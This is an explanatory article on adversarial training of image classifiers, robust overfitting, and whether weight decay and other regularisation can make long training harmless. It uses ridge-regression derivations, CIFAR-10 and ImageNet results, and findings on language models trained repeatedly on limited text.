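# Adversarial training, overfitting and regularisation: when long training does no harm

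## What is adversarial training, and what does it mean for it to overfit?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool by training them on inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors. The attack is rerun at every training step against the current model. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "horse" or "ship". A classifier that labels nearly every ordinary picture correctly can mislabel most of them after an adversarial perturbation, a change to each pixel so small that a person would hardly notice it. Stronger attacks have broken most of the proposed defences against these perturbations, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the most reliable defence known.

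If adversarial training goes on too long, image classifiers often become less robust on new images while their robustness on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on robust training for compact networks, still lists it among the method's difficulties. The obvious remedy is to stop training early, but whether that is necessary depends on what causes the decline, and the length of training is only one possible cause.

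### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its average loss on a set of labelled examples is low, the loss being a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses: the loss should be low on the worst permitted version of each example. For a training set of $n$ images, the objective is

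$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The attack adds the perturbation $\delta_i$, a list of the same length, to the image. The condition $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ means no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, turns the perturbed image into a probability for each class. $L$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

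The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which changes the weights to make the loss low even in this worst case. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as an average over every image that might occur. A real training run averages over only $n$ images, and overfitting is possible because the two averages differ.

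Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, since the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, because the loss goes up). It starts from a random perturbation and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

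Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 values from 0 to 255. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, each value may move by at most 8 levels up or down. With a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255, each step moves it by 2 levels.

Suppose that one red value in a picture of a horse is 120, and that the random start has raised it by 5, to 125. The attack computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the picture's 3,072 values would raise the loss. For this red value the gradient is positive. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the value goes up by a fixed step of 2, to 127. If the gradient is positive again at the next step, the value would reach 129, which is 9 levels above the original. The limit is 8, so the clipping (the "projection"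 in the name) brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 values move by the same rule at each step. Training commonly uses ten such steps, enough for a value to travel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

Training then updates the weights as usual, but on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial training loss fall steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a single run seldom misses a much worse perturbation that a gradient-based search could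 have found. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a given attack perturbs them, and robust error is the remainder. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the attack has to be stated. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

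*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 1 to 6 raised robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49.1% to 56.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

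PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack to make such errors less likely. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

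AutoAttack remains the standard test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) took its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy. RobustBench supplied 98 CIFAR-10 models at $\epsilon$ = 8/255. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% AutoAttack accuracy when the best clean accuracy was close to 100%. Because AutoAttack is slow, researchers who track robustness often use PGD during training. PGD is good enough to show whether robustness is rising or falling, provided that the attack stays the same throughout.

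The network learns from the training set, which in CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 images. The test set holds images kept back for the final measurement. The validation set is also kept out of training, and researchers use it to make choices such as when to stop. An epoch is training on as many examples as the original training set holds, even when extra images are added. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues trained some networks on 5 million artificially generated images, nearly all of them used only once, and counted this as 100 CIFAR-10 epochs.

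A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and most schedules lower it during training so the weights can settle. Rice and colleagues, for instance, started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

### Two meanings of overfitting

"Overfitting" has two meanings in machine learning. One is a large generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines this gap using the error over the whole population of possible examples, which test-set error only estimates. The other is a fall in performance on new data while training accuracy rises, which *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025) gives as the textbook definition.

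The two senses of overfitting are easy to confuse. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a paper on simulating particle detectors, first links overfitting to a large generalisation gap, then describes its typical sign as a validation error that "remains constant or increases" while training error falls. Someone deciding when to stop training needs to know which of the two is happening. The invented figures below give the robust accuracy, in per cent, of two networks, A and B.

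| Epoch | A: training | A: test | A: gap | B: training | B: test | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 49 | 9 | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| 100 | 80 | 53 | 27 | 62 | 53 | 9 |
| 200 | 97 | 54 | 43 | 78 | 47 | 31 |

Network A ends with a much larger gap than network B, 43 points against 31, but its last checkpoint is its best. Its test accuracy would have been a point lower if training had stopped at epoch 100. Network B loses 6 points of test accuracy between epoch 100 and epoch 200. This loss is its best-to-last drop, which is robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust test accuracy at the last. Only the drop measures harm from training too long, which is the subject here. A large gap is not a reason to stop early, though it may be a good reason to want more data or a different method.

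The drop is an imperfect measure. Accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and the best of many fluctuating figures is a little above their average, so a curve that is really flat can still show a small drop. Rice and colleagues reduced the noise in the final accuracy by averaging the last five epochs. The drop is also a net figure, so it can hide forgetting. Stern and colleagues counted separately the test images that a network newly gets right and those that it used to get right but now gets wrong. They found some forgetting even in ordinary networks whose overall accuracy kept improving.

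Catastrophic overfitting is a third phenomenon, despite its similar name. It occurs mainly when training uses an attack with a single gradient step. The network learns to resist that attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a run in which this robustness fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on images outside the training set, under the same attack used in training.

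### Regularisation, and the puzzle

Regularisation is anything that steers training away from solutions that fit the training set but predict poorly on new data. The oldest form is a penalty added to the loss. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, and the second term of the TRADES loss penalises predictions that change under attack. Data augmentation alters the training images at random, by shifting or mirroring them, masking out a patch, or blending two pictures and their labels. Weight averaging uses the average of the weights from many training steps as the final model, which smooths out the changes between steps. More data, whether collected or artificially generated, leaves fewer solutions that fit every example and still predict badly. Modern recipes combine these methods. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, used the TRADES loss, weight decay, weight averaging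 and generated images.

Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out data, is also a form of regularisation. Other forms change the solution that training heads towards, whereas early stopping ends training before it gets there. It works well and needs little held-out data. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the stopping point and got a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

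Ordinary image classifiers rarely need early stopping. Rice and colleagues describe the common practice as using a very large network and training it for as long as possible, well past the point where it fits the training set exactly, because test performance typically keeps improving. Stern and colleagues write that a decline with more epochs is "almost never observed" in deep networks. Adversarial training uses the same architectures and images and much the same optimiser, but the decline is common there and often amounts to several points of robust accuracy.

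Ordinary classifiers can also get worse for a while during training when many labels are wrong, and so can language models that go over a small body of text too many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens (word fragments) and saw the loss on new text start to rise after enough repetitions. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it larger models kept doing better where they had previously begun to do worse. This shows that the usual amount of regularisation can be far too little when data are scarce. It does not show that such training could run for ever, because Kim and colleagues still tuned the number of epochs.

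That suggests that the harm from long training depends on where training converges rather than on its length as such. Regularisation helps to determine that end point. It is adequate, in the sense used here, if it ensures that the final weights perform about as well on new images as any earlier ones. Stopping early then gains nothing, and long training only uses more computing time. If the final weights are worse than earlier ones, long training does harm because it reaches them. If this explanation is right, better regularisation with the same number of epochs should shrink the best-to-last drop towards zero.

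## Why can a regularised model be trained indefinitely without getting worse?

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features, is the simplest setting for answering this question. It involves no attack or neural network, and an exact formula describes the effect of training time. The formula shows when the final weights are worse than earlier ones and how a penalty on the weights prevents that. Deep networks follow the formula only loosely, so experiments are needed to determine how much of the result carries over.

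### How far training fits each direction

Ridge regression looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is a table of features with one row for each of the $n$ examples, $y$ is the list of targets, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a step downhill. If the steps are very small, the path is close to a smooth curve known as gradient flow, and the time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

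Features usually overlap, but a rotation of the axes splits the problem into separate problems with one coefficient each. Each new axis, or direction, has a curvature $s$ that measures how much the training inputs vary along it. Where they vary a lot, $s$ is large and the data determine the coefficient well. Where they hardly vary, $s$ is small and noise in the targets can move the estimate a long way. Let $w$ now stand for the coefficient in one direction, and $b$ for the value that fits the training data best when there is no penalty. Gradient flow changes $w$ at the rate

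$$\frac{dw}{dt}=s\,(b-w)-\lambda w$$

The data term pushes $w$ towards $b$ and the penalty pushes it back towards zero. The two balance at $w=sb/(s+\lambda)$, and the distance to that point shrinks at the rate $s+\lambda$. Starting from zero, this gives

$$w(t)=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\Big(1-e^{-(s+\lambda)t}\Big)\,b$$

The factor in front of $b$ is the share of the unpenalised estimate that has been fitted. If $\lambda$ is zero, this share approaches 1 in every direction with any curvature, but it takes longer in weak directions. It reaches 95% at about $t=3$ when $s$ is 1, and at about $t=300$ when $s$ is 0.01. With a penalty, the share never exceeds $s/(s+\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.25$, that limit is 80% when $s$ is 1 but less than 4% when $s$ is 0.01. The penalty therefore mainly limits fitting in directions about which the data contain little information.

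### A worked example

Whether a complete fit does harm depends on the noise. Let $c$ be the true coefficient and $v$ the variance of the unpenalised estimate $b$ from one sample of data to the next. If training has fitted a share $g$, the expected squared error of the coefficient is

$$(1-g)^2c^2+g^2v$$

The first term is the error from fitting too little, and the second is the error from fitting noise. Their sum is lowest when $g=c^2/(c^2+v)$.

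In a weak direction with $s=0.01$, $c=0.2$ and $v=1$, the noise is typically five times as large as the coefficient. The ideal share is then 3.8%, which gives an error of 0.038, compared with 0.040 if the coefficient is left at zero. Fitting this direction can therefore reduce the error only slightly, while fitting too much of it can increase the error greatly.

| Time | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 0.01 | Error, λ = 0.25 |
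|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.405 | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.260 | 0.038 |

Without a penalty, the error is lowest near $t=3.9$ and then rises to 1, about 26 times the minimum. A penalty of 0.01 limits the share to 50%, which is still far too high, and the error rises to 0.26. A penalty of 0.25 limits the share to exactly the ideal 3.8%, and the error falls to 0.038 and stays there. Adding a regulariser is therefore not enough to stop the error from rising, because a weak one only makes the rise smaller.

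If the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2$, then $v=\sigma^2/(ns)$, and the limit stays at or below the ideal share whenever $\lambda\ge\sigma^2/(nc^2)$. The curvature cancels out, so the required penalty depends only on the noise, the number of examples and the true signal. It increases with the noise and decreases with the number of examples. A direction with no true signal would need an infinite penalty, so with any finite $\lambda$ some directions get slightly worse as training goes on. The important quantity is the error summed over all directions. If new inputs vary equally in every direction, this sum is also the expected prediction error, apart from noise in the new targets.

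### Time and penalty set the same dial

Stopping early and adding a penalty both limit the fitted share, and each can be converted into the other. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that unpenalised gradient flow, stopped at time $t$, gives exactly the solution of a penalised problem. The equivalent penalty in a direction of curvature $s$ is $s/(e^{st}-1)$. For small $s$ this is close to $1/t$, so a common rule of thumb matches a stopping time $t$ with a penalty of $1/t$. In the example, stopping at 3.9 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.25.

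The same algebra works when training already includes a penalty. Stopping at time $t$ then amounts to a total penalty of

$$\lambda+\frac{s+\lambda}{e^{(s+\lambda)t}-1}$$

The second term is the regularisation that comes from limited training time. It shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the total regularisation falls towards $\lambda$ but never below it. If $\lambda$ is large enough, early stopping brings no further benefit, which is why a suitably regularised linear model can be trained indefinitely.

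Early stopping and ridge regression are only approximately equivalent across several directions at once. Stopping at $t=4$ acts like a penalty of 0.245 where $s$ is 0.01, but 0.019 where $s$ is 1. Ridge regression applies the same $\lambda$ in every direction, so no single penalty reproduces a stopping time exactly. The results are still often close. Ali and colleagues prove that with $\lambda=1/t$ the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge, for any features and training time. If both methods use their best setting, and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, it was 1.004. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, likewise found a difference of under 3% in a linear model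 with random inputs.

Ridge has the advantage in those comparisons because the signal is about equally strong in every direction. Suppose the example gains a second direction with $s=1$, a true coefficient of 1 and the same noise in the targets. The ideal penalty is 0.01 in this direction and 0.25 in the weak one, so no single penalty suits both. The ideal stopping times, 4.6 and 3.9, are close enough that a single time does. The best early-stopped model has a total error of 0.048, while the model with the best single penalty, about 0.09, ends at 0.058.

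Other numbers can give the same result. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the excess error of gradient descent is always at most a constant factor times that of ridge with comparable regularisation. But even with the best penalty, ridge's excess error can be larger than gradient descent's by a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size. A plain penalty can therefore remove most of the harm from long training and still leave a higher error than a well-chosen early checkpoint.

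### What makes regularisation adequate

The definition of "adequate" regularisation compares the model that training converges to with the models it passes through on the way. If "adequate" meant only that long training did no harm, it would be circular to claim that long training does no harm when regularisation is adequate.

For ridge regression, gradient descent converges to $(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, which does not depend on training time. We can compute this solution directly and test it on new data without running gradient descent. A deep network has no such formula, but an equivalent experiment is to fix the regularisation, train for several times as long, and see whether the best-to-last drop stays near zero. If the drop grows, the regularisation was inadequate. A curve that is still flat after 2,000 epochs is stronger evidence than one that is flat after 200, because overfitting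 in the weak directions appears last.

The penalty must also be weak enough to let the model learn, because a penalty that prevented all learning would also produce no drop in performance. In the example with two directions, the error is 1.04 before training starts.

| Penalty | Lowest error during training | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 1.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.270 |
| 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
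| 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 0.25 on the weak direction, 0.01 on the strong one | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Penalties of 0.25 and 100 both remove the drop completely. But with a penalty of 100 the model learns almost nothing, and with 0.25 it ends much worse than an unpenalised model stopped in time. So a regularised model must both avoid the drop and end about as good as the best that early stopping can achieve with weaker regularisation. Only the last row of the table meets both conditions fully. The penalty of 0.09 comes fairly close, and whether it is good enough depends on how much accuracy a user is willing to give up to avoid choosing a stopping time. The table also suggests that if one regulariser fails at every strength, this need not count against the general claim, because the regulariser may have the wrong form.

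### Why models without a penalty often escape harm

Without a penalty, the formula implies that training eventually fits every direction with any curvature completely, including the noise. Yet people train very large networks with little or no penalty and often see no decline. Part of the explanation is implicit bias, a tendency of the training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others. When a linear model has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares.

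Advani and Saxe trace this to what they call a frozen subspace. If the training inputs do not vary along some direction, the curvature and gradient along that direction are always zero, so the weights there keep their starting values. Training cannot add noise to them, however long it lasts. The starting values must be small, because training never removes them.

The dangerous directions are those with small but non-zero curvature. Advani and Saxe worked out how common they are for random inputs with a typical length of 1. If the model has as many parameters as there are examples, the curvatures extend down to zero and long training can ruin the model. With twice as many parameters as examples, the smallest non-zero curvature is about 0.09, and with ten times as many it is about 0.47. The final noise in a direction is proportional to $1/s$, so a very large model is safer than a medium-sized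 one. In their simulations with non-linear networks, training too long also did the most damage when the network was the same size as the dataset, and less when it was smaller or larger.

This peak is part of a wider pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit the training set exactly, and then falls again. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best choice of L2 penalty removes the peak in certain linear regression problems, and shows in experiments that it can reduce the peak in neural networks. Test error can also rise and fall in a similar way over training time, as in the classifiers that get worse for a while when many labels are wrong. A rise in test error partway through training therefore doesn't prove that the final model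 will be bad.

Long training can do harm even without noisy labels. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyse linear models built on random features, with noiseless targets. When the numbers of parameters and examples are equal, part of the expected test error still grows with the square root of training time. The random choice of features is itself a source of variance. When the two numbers differ, this growth eventually stops.

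Training indefinitely without a penalty is less safe in classification than in regression. If a linear classifier can separate its training classes perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss, so without a penalty the weights grow forever, although their direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the classes. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study this case with more parameters than examples. With early stopping, the excess loss on new data vanishes as the amount of training data grows. At convergence, the excess loss is infinite, because the classifier gets some new examples wrong and its confidence has grown without limit. The error rate is also worse: the early-stopped classifier needs only polynomially many examples, while any classifier that fits its training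 data exactly needs exponentially many. These results concern particular linear problems, and image classifiers often do much better, but they show that implicit bias cannot always replace a penalty.

### Weight decay in deep networks

In ridge regression, the penalty gives the loss a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. The loss is then convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and gradient descent arrives there from any start. Weight decay in a deep network gives no such guarantee. The smallest possible example has two weights, $u$ and $v$, one in each of two layers, with an input of 1 and a target of 1:

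$$\tfrac12(uv-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$$

With $\lambda=0.25$, this loss has two lowest points, with both weights at 0.87 or both at −0.87. The prediction $uv$ is 0.75 at each, whereas ridge regression with the same $\lambda$ would give 0.80. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, the only minimum is where both weights are zero, so the network learns nothing.

Here the two solutions give identical predictions, but a network with millions of weights has many low points in its loss that give different predictions. The starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the examples all influence where training ends. The quality of the end point therefore depends on more than the strength of the penalty, and has to be measured.

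Weight decay also changes how fast a network learns. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer does not change the output, so penalising their size does not restrict what the network can compute. But doubling the weights also halves the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate changes them by only a quarter as much relative to their size. This relative change is the effective learning rate. Weight decay raises it by keeping the weights small, which also increases the influence of the random choice of examples at each step.

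D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps only by changing the course of training. In image networks that pass over the data many times, they find that it strengthens the regularising effect of the randomness in gradient descent. In language models that see nearly all their text only once, it lowers the training loss and makes training more stable. These language models had little opportunity to overfit, so the effect of weight decay on language models trained over many passes remains open.

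### Language models that reread their text

Language models trained repeatedly on a small body of text get worse in a predictable way, which makes them a good test. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 million to 100 million tokens, without weight decay. The loss on new text reached its minimum after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

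The usual weight decay of 0.1 is too weak to prevent this. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports overfitting at 0.1 and steady improvement up to 0.5, the highest value in the comparison. Kim and colleagues found the best value to be 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for models with 600 million or more. (These numbers are not comparable with $\lambda$ in the example above, because the optimiser applies the decay differently.)

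*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search over five model sizes and four amounts of text. For a model with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the lowest loss was 3.88 with a decay of 0.1, reached after 8 epochs, and 3.42 with a decay of 1.6 and a retuned learning rate, reached after 16 epochs. The best decay fell as the amount of text grew. For four of the five model sizes, its value at 400 million tokens was exactly a quarter of its value at 100 million. The linear formula gives the same ratio, because its required penalty is inversely proportional to the number of examples. The match may be partly luck, as the search moved mostly in factors of two and the number of epochs also changed.

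Xu and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, tuned the number of epochs too, so neither search shows what longer training would do. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, come closer to measuring the harm itself. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and estimated how much higher the loss was than it would have been with the same amount of fresh text. In their simplest formula, this extra loss is

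$$P\cdot R\cdot\frac{N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of distinct tokens. The coefficient $P$ expresses how badly a given training recipe tolerates repetition. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 reduced it further.

Repetition still did some harm even with the stronger decay. The stronger decay also made models worse when they saw the text only once, and it helped only above a certain computing budget, where the text was repeated enough. In the formula, the extra loss grows without limit, whereas the error in the ridge example levels off. 16 epochs may be too few to show whether a curve will level off.

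Averaging several models also reduces the harm. Each training run fits partly different noise, so some of it cancels when the predictions of independent runs are combined. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, averaging four models made the late rise in loss smaller and moved the best stopping point later, by a factor of about 1.5 on their fitted trend. Kim and colleagues found that the members of a large ensemble should train for more epochs and with less weight decay than a model used alone, which is consistent with averaging providing some of the regularisation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used averaging to apply far more computation to the same text. A single model stops improving after a few passes, so they saved a copy every two epochs and combined the copies. With 100 million tokens, the combined copies had a loss of 3.003 after a total of 256 epochs and 2.987 after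 960.

The longest runs come from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the training task is never quite the same twice. Xu and colleagues trained three of these models on 100 million tokens with a weight decay of only 0.1. The model with 140 million parameters did best at epoch 789 of 800, and the one with 257 million at epoch 483 of 500. Ordinary models of those sizes did best with 16 and 8 epochs at the same decay. The largest diffusion model, with 664 million parameters, did best at epoch 141 of 500, so random hiding and weak decay were not enough to stop it from getting worse with further training. Its best loss was 3.68, which much stronger weight decay lowered to 3.39. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that 96 passes over a billion tokens did such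 models little harm even without weight decay, though adding it still improved the final result.

Weight decay does not always help when training data is repeated. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the benefit of weight decay disappears when an already trained model continues training on a small amount of new text. More repeats also do not always cause more harm. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, so repeating each document more often meant using fewer of them. The loss on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats and lower when a very small set of documents was repeated more often.

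## What happens when image classifiers are adversarially trained for too long?

Rice and colleagues showed that robust overfitting occurs in a study of more than 75 trained models. They also tried most of the obvious remedies, and their results are the main evidence that regularisation cannot replace early stopping.

### The decline on four datasets

Rice and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, SVHN has photographs of digits from house numbers, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On each dataset, they trained against two kinds of PGD attack. An L-infinity attack, the kind described so far, limits the change to each pixel value separately. An L2 attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can alter a few values a lot or many values slightly.

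For the three datasets of small images, the perturbation limits were 8/255 for L-infinity and 128/255 for L2. The attack took ten steps, and training lasted 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, a common value. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training two robust models released by another group. The table gives robust test error in per cent. "Best" is the lowest error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

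| Dataset | Attack | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | L2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

Robust error rose in all eight cases. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity attack, it rose by 8.2 points. Chance fluctuations cannot explain that rise, because the standard deviation over the last five epochs was only 0.4 points. The 1.2-point rise on SVHN is less convincing, because noise alone can produce a small rise.

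Tracking only clean accuracy often won't reveal the decline in robust accuracy, and can make longer training look slightly helpful. In the L-infinity run on CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, and on SVHN it fell from 10.2% to 10.0%.

The ImageNet figures need more caution. The released L-infinity model had a robust error of 66.4%. Further training lowered this to 62.7%, then raised it to 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points in the final robust error. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model was getting worse in general, and the rise in robust error is hard to compare with the rises on smaller images. The size of the ImageNet L2 perturbation is also unclear. The published paper gives both 76/255 and 128/255, and Rice and colleagues give a radius of 3 in the preprint's appendix.

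### The learning rate and the timing of the decline

On CIFAR-10, robust test error falls sharply when the learning rate is first cut, from 0.1 to 0.01. It reaches its minimum within a few epochs and then rises, with most of the increase coming shortly after the cut.

The SVHN runs suggest that the level of the learning rate matters more than the cut itself. They started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reach only at epoch 100, and their robust error began to rise before any cut, from the ninth epoch with the L2 attack. Rice and colleagues infer that robust performance begins to decline once the learning rate is below some threshold. The ImageNet L2 model fits this pattern, since it hardly changed until they lowered its rate to 0.001. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) also reports stronger late declines after the rate drops.

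If the sudden cut were to blame, a gentler schedule should help. Rice and colleagues tried four on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network:

- ten equal steps from 0.1 to 0.01, spread over 500 epochs
- a straight-line fall from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a smooth cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs
- a cyclic schedule, which climbs from zero to 0.2 and then returns to zero

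The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none had a best checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding a decline, with its best checkpoint near the end of training. Stretching it to 300 epochs worsened both its best and final error.

Keeping the learning rate high does not solve the problem either. When the first cut went only to 0.05, the lowest robust error was 49.3%, compared with 46.7% for the usual cut to 0.01. A cut to 0.006 lowered it to 46.0%, but robustness still declined afterwards. Training at a low rate makes the network more robust for a short time, then does harm if it continues.

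A short schedule can end training while robustness is near its best. With a single-step attack, which takes less compute, 50 epochs of the cyclic schedule gave a final robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). But this worked only with the right number of epochs, because the network learned too little in a shorter run and lost robustness in a longer one. Such a schedule is therefore a form of early stopping, since someone still has to find the right length.

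### How early stopping matched a newer method

Early stopping also changed the comparison between training methods. TRADES, which penalises predictions that change under attack, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and researchers took this as a clear advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain PGD, kept the best checkpoint, and measured a robust error of 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, the robust error was 43.2% for plain PGD and 45.0% for TRADES.

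The TRADES result itself depended on early stopping. The paper describes 100 epochs of training with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code stops after epoch 76, just after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint after that cut was the best of the run. With the 200-epoch schedule, TRADES ended with a robust error of 50.6%.

These comparisons select checkpoints by test-set performance, which inflates both methods' results. The bias is probably small, since selecting on a validation set gave almost the same result. Much of the newer method's apparent gain therefore came from when training ended.

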